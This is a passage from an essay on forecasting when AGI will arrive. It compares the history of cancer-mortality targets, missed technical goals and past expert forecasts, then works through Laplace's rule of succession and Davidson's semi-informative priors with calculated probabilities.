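Later officials set targets that an outsider can check. They mostly used the age-adjusted death rate, which is the number of cancer deaths per 100,000 people, recalculated as if the population had always had the age mix of the year 2000. Without this adjustment, an ageing country would seem to be doing worse against cancer. American cancer deaths rose by 4,981 between 2022 and 2023, for example, while the adjusted rate fell by 1.5%.

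The best source for the trend is *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), the American Cancer Society's annual review. The adjusted rate rose by about 0.5% a year from 1975 to 1991, fell by 1% a year until 2001, and has fallen by 1.5% a year since. In 2023 it was 141.4, 34% below the 1991 peak but a little under 30% below the 1975 level. The results in the table are calculated from these trends.

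| Set in | Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969, campaigners | Make cancer almost nonexistent | 1976 | Death rate still rising |
| Mid-1980s, National Cancer Institute | Halve the death rate | 2000 | About 6% lower than in 1985 |
| 2000, US health department | Cut the death rate by 21% from 1999 | 2010 | About 14% lower; target met about five years late |
| 2003, institute's director | End suffering and death from cancer | 2015 | Death rate about 17% lower than in 2003 |
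| 2022, Cancer Moonshot | Cut the death rate by at least 50% | 2047 | About 31% lower if the present trend continues |

The Cancer Letter's *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached* puts the cost of meeting the 2000 target at nearly $1.5 billion in fiscal year 1986, rising to over $2 billion in 1990. According to ACCC's *The Next Fifteen Years*, the National Cancer Institute expected existing treatments, fully applied, to cut mortality by 10–15%, and new ones to cut it by another 10%. That left about half of the planned reduction to screening and prevention. If the cancer death rate keeps falling by 1.5% a year, it will reach half its 1985 level in the mid-2040s, more than forty years late.

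The Department of Health and Human Services set the most modest target, which was to lower the rate from 200.8 in 1999 to 158.6. It is the only target the country has met.

Andrew von Eschenbach, the institute's director, had a much larger ambition in 2003. He said that science had the tools to end suffering and death from cancer by 2015, and that this was "not a pipe dream", according to The Cancer Letter's *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003). He told an audience at the UC Davis Cancer Center that he was not promising a cure, so patients might still live with the disease. According to The Cancer Letter, he argued that biomedical knowledge was growing exponentially. Perhaps it was, but Siegel and her colleagues find no change in the pace of the decline between 2001 and 2023.

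The Cancer Moonshot, which Joe Biden launched as vice president in 2016 and relaunched as president, took its name from the Apollo program and shared its optimism. The White House's *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It* (2022) set a target of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years, and Michigan Public (2022) quotes the baseline as "today's age-adjusted death rate". Meeting the target requires the rate to fall by 2.7% a year, nearly twice the present 1.5%. At the present pace, halving it would take about 46 years.

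### Smoking, screening and treatment

Siegel and colleagues estimate that 4.8 million fewer Americans died of cancer between 1991 and 2023 than would have if death rates had stayed at their peak. They credit less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but do not divide the total among the three. Each factor's share is clearer for individual cancers.

Smoking causes about 85% of American lung cancers, and the share of adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023. The lung cancer death rate has fallen by 62% among men since 1990 and by 38% among women since 2002. Comparing new cases with deaths gives only a rough estimate of how much of the recent decline comes from prevention, because deaths lag behind diagnoses. Over the most recent decade of data, new cases among men fell by 3% a year and deaths by 4.7%, so fewer cases explain nearly two-thirds of the fall in deaths. Among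 women, new cases fell by 1.3% a year and deaths by 3.5%, so fewer cases explain a little over a third. Earlier detection and better treatment account for most of the rest.

The breast cancer death rate has fallen by 44% since 1989, and one study that Siegel and colleagues cite attributes three-quarters of the decline to treatment and the rest to screening. Deaths from melanoma, a skin cancer, fell by nearly 6% a year from 2013 to 2017, even though the number of cases per person was rising. New drugs for advanced disease are the only good explanation. The decline then slowed to 1.2% a year.

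Treatment has contributed more over time. In *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), Bailar judged the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing" and attributed the first small declines mainly to less smoking and better screening. A recent study estimated that better survival among patients diagnosed at the same stage prevented nearly 174,000 deaths from 2010 to 2019. This figure is not directly comparable to the 4.8 million, which covers a much longer period.

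The large role of smoking makes cancer's record harder to use as a guide to research. Millions of people quit smoking or never started, which lowered the death rate without any advance in treatment. The 34% fall therefore overstates progress toward a cure.

Five-year survival is closer to the aim of Nixon's campaign. Researchers measure it relative to people of the same age and background without cancer. For all cancers together, it rose from 49% in the mid-1970s to 70% for people diagnosed in 2015–2021. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) calls this a "stunning victory" and credits decades of research, though the society also campaigns for research money. Earlier diagnosis raises survival even when it doesn't delay death, because the five years start sooner. Screening also raises the rate by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone.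 Survival from pancreatic cancer rose from 4% in the mid-1990s to 13%, partly because scans happen to detect a rarer and much milder type. Siegel and colleagues therefore prefer death rates as a measure of progress.

### One name for many diseases

The average conceals very different results.

| Cancer | Five-year survival, 1975–1977 | Five-year survival, 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 68% | 98% |
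| Testis | 83% | 95% |
| Breast (women) | 75% | 92% |
| Chronic myeloid leukaemia | 22% (mid-1970s) | 70% |
| Myeloma, a blood cancer | 25% | 62% |
| Lung | 12% | 28% |
| Liver | 3% | 22% |
| Pancreas | 3% | 13% |
| Body of the uterus | 87% | 81% |

Siegel and colleagues report long-term survival rates for 23 major cancer types. In the mid-1970s only thyroid cancer had a survival rate of 90% or more, and now five types do. Seven types had rates below 30% in the mid-1970s, and four still do: lung, liver, oesophagus and pancreas. Those four will cause about 36% of American cancer deaths in 2026.

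The types differ so much because their causes and weak points differ. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, a single faulty enzyme drives the disease, and a drug that blocks the enzyme gives most patients a near-normal lifespan. A virus causes nearly all cervical cancer, so a vaccine can almost eliminate the disease. Doctors have found no comparable weakness in the most common form of pancreatic cancer, which only 8% of patients survive for five years. The mix of forms within a single type can also change. Survival from cancer of the uterus has fallen mainly because aggressive forms now make up 21% of cases, up from 9% in the mid-1990s, even though survival from the less common forms has improved.

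Lasker's campaign treated these as one problem that enough money would solve. The money helped, though often indirectly. *Mission Possible?*, from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital whose staff helped get the act passed, concludes that the quick cure never came but that the act paid for the basic biology behind many later treatments. Holland had asked for that kind of research.

### If AGI also arrives in parts

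"Virtually any cognitive task" covers many problems too, and AI has solved some of them much earlier than others. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, while in November 2026 Mollick still found important gaps in one of the newest models. If each remaining ability needs its own solution, progress toward AGI could resemble progress against cancer, with some abilities arriving decades after others.

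"When will AGI arrive?" may have no single answer, just as "When did doctors cure cancer?" has none. A forecaster could give the date when AI first matches people at one hard intellectual task, at half of all tasks, or at all of them. Moving the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold from 90% of useful non-physical tasks to 70% or 99% would change the forecast date, perhaps by many years. A goal made of several parts also needs its own mathematical model, because it is complete only when the hardest part is done.

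One way to avoid the problem is to forecast the parts separately. An oncologist planning a hospital might use forecasts for lung cancer and melanoma, but would not plan around a date when all cancer ends. Similarly, a regulator worried about AI that can conduct AI research needs to know when AI will be able to do that, which could be long before or after it can teach as well as a good teacher.

The best reply is that AI developers have one method that works on many problems, which cancer researchers never had. A single neural network, trained mostly on text, can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. A more capable successor usually improves at all of these without a separate research programme for each. Cancer treatments rarely carry over so well. Chemotherapy cures most testicular cancer but not pancreatic cancer. Immunotherapy, which helps the body's defences attack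 tumours, has greatly improved survival in advanced melanoma but only modestly in advanced liver cancer.

Unlike a cancer cure, AI may also help with the research that produces its successors. Both points suggest that the abilities AI still lacks will arrive closer together than cancer cures have. How close depends on why AI still fails at some tasks. If most failures have a common cause, such as the inability to keep learning after training, one advance could remove many of them. If they have separate causes, the general method will leave some of them unsolved.

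Lasker had also inferred from early successes that the rest would follow. In 1969 drugs could cure about 2% of cancer types, while today's AI models perform well on a far larger share of cognitive tasks, so the inference is much stronger for AI. But the general method has not yet worked on the remaining tasks, and its success on other tasks may not predict success on these.

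## How late goals are, and how often they fail

The atomic bomb, the Moon landing, fusion, the artificial heart, quantum computing and the War on Cancer are a poor sample of technical goals because they are all famous. Judging all goals by the ones people remember is survivorship bias. Few people remember the nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, which President Kennedy cancelled in 1961 after the United States had spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars on it. The average time taken by the remembered successes shows only how long goals take if they succeed.

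Failures are hard to add because many of them, such as fusion power, are censored cases, meaning that the work is still going on. A forecaster who leaves them out discards the slowest goals, and one who enters them at their present age treats them as if they had all succeeded in 2026. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a solution that most such trials now use.

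### A worked example with fourteen goals

The table lists fourteen declared goals in order of duration, which is the end year minus the start year. For ongoing goals, the end year is 2026. The list is illustrative rather than a random sample, and a different list would give different numbers.

| Goal | Start | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1942 | Reached 1945 | 3 |
| Moon landing | 1961 | Reached 1969 | 8 |
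| Japan's "Fifth Generation" reasoning computers | 1982 | Ended unreached 1992 | 10 |
| Human genome sequence | 1990 | Reached 2003 | 13 |
| Malaria eradication | 1955 | Abandoned 1969 | 14 |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946 | Abandoned 1961 | 15 |
| Smallpox eradication | 1959 | Last natural case 1977 | 18 |
| Large error-corrected quantum computer | 2002 | Unreached | 24 |
| Detection of gravitational waves (the LIGO observatory) | 1990 | Reached 2015 | 25 |
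| Polio eradication | 1988 | Unreached | 38 |
| HIV vaccine | 1984 | Unreached | 42 |
| Cure for cancer | 1971 | Unreached | 55 |
| Total artificial heart | 1964 | Unreached | 62 |
| Fusion power on the grid | 1951 | Unreached | 75 |

The World Health Organization's members resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. Vaccination has since eliminated two of the three wild strains of the virus and cut cases by more than 99%, but the campaign has missed every deadline for eradicating the third strain.

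Five of the fourteen goals succeeded, after 3, 8, 13, 18 and 25 years, so the median success took 13 years. Counting all fourteen durations as if they were finished raises the median to 21 years, which is still too low.

The Kaplan–Meier method takes each success in order and calculates what fraction of the goals people were still pursuing just before it remained unreached afterwards. Multiplying these fractions together gives the share of goals still unreached. A censored goal is included for as long as anyone was pursuing it, then drops out without counting as a success or a failure.

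| Years since start | Still being pursued | Fraction that remained | Share unreached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 13/14 | 93% |
| 8 | 13 | 12/13 | 86% |
| 13 | 11 | 10/11 | 78% |
| 18 | 8 | 7/8 | 68% |
| 25 | 6 | 5/6 | 57% |

Only eleven goals remain in the third row because the Fifth Generation project drops out of the count after ten years. An estimated 43% of goals have been reached after 25 years, whereas the successes alone would suggest 100%. The share of goals still unreached never falls to one half, so the method gives no median. The median for the successes alone is 13 years. With the unreached goals included it is unknown, but probably longer than any of these programmes has lasted.

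### How fragile the estimate is

With so few goals, the 43% figure has a conventional margin of error of about 30 percentage points. What counts as reaching each goal matters even more. If the War on Cancer had aimed to cure one kind of cancer, it would count as a success after eight years, and the median would become 25 years. If fusion counted as reached when the National Ignition Facility passed breakeven in 2022, the median would be 71 years. The share of goals unreached would fall from 57% to zero at 71 years, because fusion is the only goal on the list that has been pursued that long.

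The method also assumes that goals that drop out had the same prospects as those that continued. This is reasonable for quantum computing, which drops out at 24 years only because it started in 2002. It is doubtful for the three programmes that governments ended, since officials tend to cancel programmes that are going badly. Counting those three as permanent failures lowers the share of goals reached after 25 years from 43% to 37%.

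Dividing successes by years of effort gives a rough yearly success rate. The fourteen programmes add up to 402 years of work and five successes, or about 1.2% a year. All five successes came in the first 25 years of a programme, where the rate was 2.0%. The 147 years of work after that produced none. Old goals are probably less hopeless than this suggests, because fusion and the artificial heart are on the list partly because they are well known for being late. A list that started from obscure goals would probably contain some late successes.

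The table's implications for AGI depend heavily on the start date. Counting from 2010, when DeepMind was founded, people have been pursuing AGI for sixteen years. Eight of the fourteen goals were still being pursued at that age, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 27% of such goals succeed within the next nine years, which for AGI means by 2035. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop, people have been pursuing AGI for seventy years. Only fusion has been pursued that long, so the table gives almost no evidence about what happens next.

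### Forecasts checked decades later

Much larger datasets exist, but most consist of expert forecasts and include many topics that no organised programme was pursuing. In the longest series, Japanese government researchers have asked experts about every five years since 1971 when particular advances will happen. They use the Delphi method, in which each expert answers a questionnaire alone, sees a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how panels later judged each topic in the first five surveys as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. The table combines Yokoo's counts of topics with results from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) on how the topics stood roughly twenty years after each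 survey.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

About 70% of the forecasts are usually said to have come true, but most of those were only partly realised. The panels sometimes judged partial success generously. In 1992 the experts expected artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought processes by 2017, and the panel judged this partly realised by the end of 2009, when no machine could hold an ordinary conversation. A system that only partly meets the definition of AGI is not AGI, so the column for full realisation is the better guide.

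That column falls from 28% to 10%, but the mix of topics also changed, so the fall doesn't show that technical goals became harder. The Institute for Future Engineering found that later surveys had more topics about scientific understanding and widespread adoption, and adoption is difficult to score. Near-term topics fell from 24% of the first survey to 2% of the fifth. The institute's 2023 follow-up checked 1,596 topics, mainly from the surveys of the late 1990s and 2001, and again found about 70% at least partly realised. Its list included 147 topics from 1992 that an earlier check had marked as unrealised.

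None of these figures measures lateness. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare expected years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say what year something happened. But some topics reappear in later surveys, so their expected dates can be compared. In 1977 the experts expected that by 1993 there would be a practical way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body. In 1992 they expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel, so the date had slipped by 14 to 18 years in 15 years. Over the 21 years between the first and fifth surveys, the expected date for a traffic control system that keeps city traffic flowing smoothly moved from 1983 to 2003. By the measure used earlier for fusion, both were deferred goals. The experts of 1992 also expected an HIV vaccine by 2003.

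Experts also predicted some developments too late. Between 20% and 30% of the topics they had expected to happen after the date of the check had already happened, at least in part. Just before scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, the experts had forecast that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo blames the method, because reporting the median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

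In her account, technical difficulty was the most common reason that topics failed, and it accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine. But for around 30% of the unrealised topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys, the panels cited the arrival of an alternative technology. None of the fourteen cases ended this way. The experts had expected a worldwide network of digital telephone lines by 2004, for example, and the internet made it unnecessary. The goal of AGI could be dropped for a similar reason if specialised systems did most of the profitable work first, though today's developers are plainly not planning on that.

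### American forecasts from the 1960s

RAND had tried the Delphi method on long-range forecasting before the Japanese surveys began. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For each possible event, the researchers worked out the year by which each expert gave it an even chance of happening, and reported the median.

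One of their examples proved accurate. The panel's final median forecast was that correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes would become feasible in 2000. In April of that year, French doctors reported the first clear success of gene therapy, in children with an inherited immune deficiency, although several of the children later developed leukaemia.

Another example gives reason for caution about all such dates. In the second questionnaire, the median year for drugs that control personality was 2050. The researchers made the question more precise and shared the experts' reasons with the group, and the median moved to 2000 and then to 1983. The date moved 67 years within a few months, with almost no new evidence about the technology, so it mostly reflected how people read the question. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, two ways of asking about full automation produced dates 56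 years apart.

The panel on automation also considered a machine that could understand a printed IQ test and score above 150. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many of the 1964 predictions came true, and mentions artificial organs and oral contraceptives. The pill was easy to predict because American regulators had approved it in 1960. The same list of 31 scientific breakthroughs included control of gravity and the use of telepathy in communications, so a few striking successes are weak evidence about the success rate.

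Another set of forecasts does have a proper success rate. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half to be good forecasts that came true in time. A later review by Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, found the method reasonable. If "very likely" meant a chance of at least 80%, about eighty or more of the forecasts should have come true.

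About 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a much higher share than in other fields. In the Japanese data, too, information technology forecasts were often fully realised, while energy and transport forecasts rarely were. This helps the case for AGI, which belongs to the field with the best record. However, success in computing was uneven. Experts in 1992 expected that by 2009 software checking would have made large programs quick to write and free of errors, and Yokoo lists this among the failures. Cheaper storage and faster networks followed trends that engineers already understood, whereas AGI requires a new ability.

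### Overruns and long tails

The best evidence on lateness comes from ordinary projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has spent decades collecting the planned and actual results of large projects, including railways, dams, power stations and computer systems. His book with the journalist Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), draws on more than 16,000 of them. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. In an earlier study of 245 large dams, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that eight in ten finished late and that the average dam took 44% longer than planned.

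The distribution of overruns matters more than the average. Computer projects overran their budgets by 73% on average, but this was not typical. About 18% overran by at least half, and the average overrun among those was 447%. Flyvbjerg calls such distributions fat-tailed, meaning that extreme results are common enough to dominate the average. More than half of nuclear power stations also overran by at least half, compared with about 2% of solar farms. Solar farms do well because builders install thousands of identical panels and learn from each one, while a nuclear power station is often close to a first attempt.

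How much a long wait so far should lengthen a forecast depends on how often goals take far longer than average. If an unreached goal has the same chance of being reached every year, the expected wait is the same however long people have already waited. Suppose instead that the chance of a goal lasting beyond a given number of years halves each time that number doubles. A goal still unreached after 10 years would then have an even chance of taking at least another 10, and one unreached after 70 years would have an even chance of taking at least another 70. Counting from 1956, that puts AGI's median date in about 2096. Nobody has shown that grand technical goals follow this pattern, but the goals with deadlines in the fourteen-case table look more like it than like a cluster around the average. Apollo and the genome project met their deadlines, while polio eradication has taken more than three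 times its planned twelve years and the artificial heart about ten times the expected six.

Most of Flyvbjerg's projects use known methods, so they would fall outside the class of declared goals. His overruns measure how badly people plan things they know how to build, and a project that also needs a discovery should do worse. His percentages don't apply directly to AGI, because AI companies have no common plan against which to measure an overrun. His data also come mainly from finished projects, which leaves out goals that people gave up.

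### Countries that tried to build the bomb

Few records of technical goals include the failures. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, compiled one of national efforts to obtain nuclear weapons. Of the 34 countries that tried, nine (about 26%) succeeded. He was unsure about the history of six of the others. Excluding those six, the successful countries took 14 years on average (standard deviation 13), and the unsuccessful ones stopped after an average of 20 years (standard deviation 11).

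Looking only at the nuclear powers suggests that a bomb takes about 14 years to build. Adding the other nineteen countries gives nine successes in roughly 500 years of combined effort, or 1.8% a year. This is close to the 2.0% a year for the fourteen goals over their first 25 years, though that may be a coincidence. The count also depends on how success is defined. The nine exclude South Africa, which built six bombs and later dismantled them, so at least ten countries have built one.

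Most of these countries knew from the start that a bomb was possible, because the United States had exploded one in 1945. That should have made their task easier than the search for AGI. But many failed for reasons that had little to do with physics. Some accepted an ally's protection or gave in to foreign pressure, and Switzerland's effort consisted largely of committees and reports. The record is therefore better evidence of how often governments lose interest than of how hard the technology is.

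### Davidson's list of successes

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, considers ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most relevant of his four reference classes. As evidence that such fields often succeed, he cites eleven successes with a median completion time of 75 years. The supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists ten and gives a mean of 78 years. The figures can be reconciled because one of the ten, on DNA, has two end dates, and counting them separately gives eleven spans with a mean of 78 years and a median of 75.

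| Advance | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, from before physicists knew of the strong nuclear force | 1930 | 1945 | 15 |
| Understanding how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927 | 1957 | 30 |
| Most classes of antibiotic | 1900 | 1962 | 62 |
| Powered flight to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet | 1900 | 1969 | 69 |
| First general-purpose computer to three billion internet users | 1945 | 2015 | 70 |
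| The standard model of particle physics | 1895 | 1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of Britain and the United States | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Lavoisier's elements to the periodic table | 1789 | 1871 | 82 |
| Reading, writing and editing DNA | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
| First solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881 | 2017 | 136 |
| First commercial steam engine to 80% of American power | 1712 | 1860 | 148 |

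Few of these were declared goals. No organisation set out in 1895 to produce the standard model, and nobody in 1881 was aiming for 2.6% of the world's electricity. Most of the spans start when people knew little about a subject and end when they had achieved something impressive, so choosing different end points would change the average. The four spans that end with widespread use (the internet, electrification, solar power and steam) also include the time people took to adopt a technology after its invention. Without those four, the mean falls to 61 years and the median to 69. Under the working definition, the adoption of AGI is separate from its arrival.

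The atomic bomb is the clearest declared goal on the list, yet the list counts from 1930, when nobody had proposed such a weapon. Counting from the government's commitment in 1942 reduces the time from fifteen years to three and a half. The same change reduces the Moon landing's time from 69 years to eight. The averages therefore overstate how long successful declared goals took. The list also overstates how often such goals succeed, because it includes only successes.

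Davidson acknowledges this selection bias. He presents the list as an aid to intuition, mainly to argue against giving AGI a tiny chance, and says he would ideally have collected data on how often ambitious fields succeed. His partial defence is that his model counts only years in which a serious field keeps up its effort, and researchers would probably have abandoned a hopeless goal early. Their continued work on AGI would then suggest that AGI resembles the goals that were achieved.

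The fourteen goals give that defence only limited support. Governments did drop the nuclear-powered aircraft and malaria eradication within fifteen years. But serious researchers have worked on five other goals for 38 years or more without success, so persistence alone is a weak sign. Davidson divides his conservative estimate of the yearly chance of AGI by three, partly because of such failures. The size of that cut is a judgement, because nobody has compiled a matching list of ambitious fields that failed.

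## From past failure to a probability: the rule of succession and semi-informative priors

Davidson needed a yearly chance of success for a goal that nobody has reached. The observed success rate can't be used for this, because nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since 1956 and the rate is therefore zero. By the same reasoning, a forecaster in 1968 would have put the chance of a Moon landing at zero.

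About two centuries ago, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the reverse of this problem. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The observed success rate is 100%, but someone who has seen only three sunrises shouldn't be certain of a fourth.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance, *p*, of rising each day, and that the observer has no idea what *p* is, so he treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If he knew *p*, the chance of *n* sunrises in a row would be *p*ⁿ. Averaging *p*ⁿ over all the possible values of *p* gives 1/(*n* + 1). The average chance of *n* + 1 sunrises in a row is, in the same way, 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance of another sunrise after *n* of them:

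(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Under the rule of succession, the chance of another sunrise is 80% after three sunrises and 99.97% after ten years of them. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies trends in AI, gives an easy way to remember the rule. The observer adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and then calculates the share of all days that had a sunrise.

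For AGI, each failed year corresponds to a sunrise, so after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years through 2020, which gives 1/66 for 2021. The chance of failure in all sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

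The same rule gives absurd probabilities for the early years, though this one looks sensible. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast, which was far too early, still allowed twenty years.

The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial, the period that counts as one attempt. With two-year trials the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%, although the choice of trial length changes nothing about AI. This distortion fades with time because the two imaginary observations matter less. After 64 years they hardly matter, and monthly trials give the same 20% chance by 2036 as yearly ones.

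Davidson's main objection to the 20% is that it comes from a forecaster whose only reason for doubt is the record of failure since 1956. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first few years, so she should have been doubtful before work began. Lowering her early forecast lowers the later one too.

He illustrates the mistake with a new building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule suggests that it will stand for about another month, but most buildings last much longer. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* objects that a forecaster who has seen other buildings should use that knowledge, but one who has never seen a building has nothing better than the rule, and her guess is reasonable even though it is wrong. The dispute is about whether past goals can inform a forecast about AGI the way other buildings inform a forecast about a new one. If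 AGI resembles nothing that people have tried before, the forecaster is left with Laplace's rule and its 91%.

### A version that ignores trial length

Making the trials shorter and shorter removes one of the two faults. After *T* years of failure, Laplace's chance of success in the next *t* years then approaches *t*/(*T* + *t*), whatever the unit of time. Seventy years of failure give a chance of 12.5% for the next ten years and 50% for the next seventy. This is the halving pattern described earlier, which statisticians call a Pareto distribution, and it puts AGI's median date in about 2096.

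Davidson reports that in 2013 Fallenstein and Mennen used Laplace's rule as one argument for forecasting AGI with a Pareto distribution. He also credits them with arguing against a normal distribution, because a forecaster who used one would become more confident of success in the next year with each year of failure, even after 500 years.

The Pareto version is still optimistic in the way Laplace's rule is. After one year of failure, it gives a 50% chance of success in the second year, and after thirty years of failure, it gives the same chance of success by year sixty. Davidson thinks this is reasonable only once a goal has taken far longer than people first expected, because by then the failures are the main reason for doubt.

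### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method and changes its starting assumptions. A prior is the probability that someone assigns before seeing the evidence. He calls his version semi-informative because common sense and reference classes shape it, while knowledge of how AI works does not. It has four inputs:

1. The first-trial probability, written 1/*N*, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule makes it 1/2.
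2. The number of virtual successes, *v*, is the number of imaginary successes the forecaster starts with. A larger number makes her slower to change her mind. Laplace's rule uses one.
3. The start date is the point before which failures don't count, usually 1956.
4. The trial is a calendar year here, though Davidson also counts trials in units of research and computation.

After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). With one virtual success this becomes 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of failing in the next *m* trials is again a product in which almost everything cancels. What remains is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), so the chance of at least one success is

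*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *N* = 300, 64 failures and the sixteen years to 2036, this gives 16/379, or 4.2%, the figure in Davidson's report. Before any failures, the chance of success reaches one half after *N* − 1 trials, so choosing *N* = 300 means that a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of taking longer than about 300 years.

The table gives results for several values of *N*. Davidson calculated the first column of results. The other two are new calculations from the same formula, assuming that nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026.

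| First-trial probability | By 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | By 2036, seen from the end of 2026 | By 2100, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 38% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 51% |

All of these are far below the 2026 forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the most cautious of the three groups compared earlier, gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, which implies a yearly hazard of about 2%. The yearly chance for *N* = 300 is now 1/370, or 0.27%.

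The long wait accounts for little of this caution. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, while under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/72. Someone who expected a goal to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. Davidson concludes that seventy years without AGI is a poor reason to give it a tiny chance in the next decade. A tiny chance has to come from a belief, held before the work began, that AGI would take many centuries. Epoch AI agrees that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036.

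This also solves the problem of trial length, as long as the forecaster chooses *N* to match her estimate of how likely AGI was to arrive over a long period. Suppose she thinks AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in its first century. She then needs *N* = 300 with yearly trials, or about 3,600 with monthly trials. Given no AGI by the end of 2020, both give a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

### How much the other two inputs matter

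The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failure lowers the initial probability estimate. Davidson illustrates this with a forecaster who starts at 1/100 per year.

| Virtual successes | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

Fifty failures are not very surprising if the chance of success is 1/100 a year, so he thinks a fall to 1/600 is far too large. A hundred failures in a row would have only about a 37% chance, so he thinks a fall to 1/110 is too small. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed his report, suggested that if AGI clearly belonged to one class of similarly difficult goals, a forecaster could be confident of her first estimate and use more virtual successes.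 AGI is loosely linked to several very different classes, which is a reason to use fewer.

The effect of the start date depends on *N* and on how much weight earlier years get. People have always tried to save themselves work, so someone might count failures from 5000 BC. If every year since then were a full trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 0.2% for almost any *N*. But technology advanced very slowly in the ancient world, so a year then should count for less than a modern one. Davidson tries weighting each year by world population, by economic growth and by technological progress, and finds that the years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern ones. Laplace's 20% then falls to between 5% and 7%, while the 4.2% for *N* = 300 falls only to about 3%. Counting from 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly the computing power of a brain, raises the 4.2% only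 to 4.8%.

The result therefore depends mainly on *N*, which is also the input with the weakest evidence behind it.

### What four reference classes imply for N

Davidson uses four reference classes to narrow the range.

| Reference class | His reasoning | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious field is trying to build | Chance of success in the first century at least 3%, conservatively 25%; optimistically, 50% within 50 years | Above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | Most |
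| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten would transform society, and fewer than half of one should arrive per decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Share of open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class is based on the list of eleven successes and the allowance for forgotten failures described earlier. It is the only class that makes AGI look fairly likely, and Davidson's central estimate of 1/300 is this class's conservative figure.

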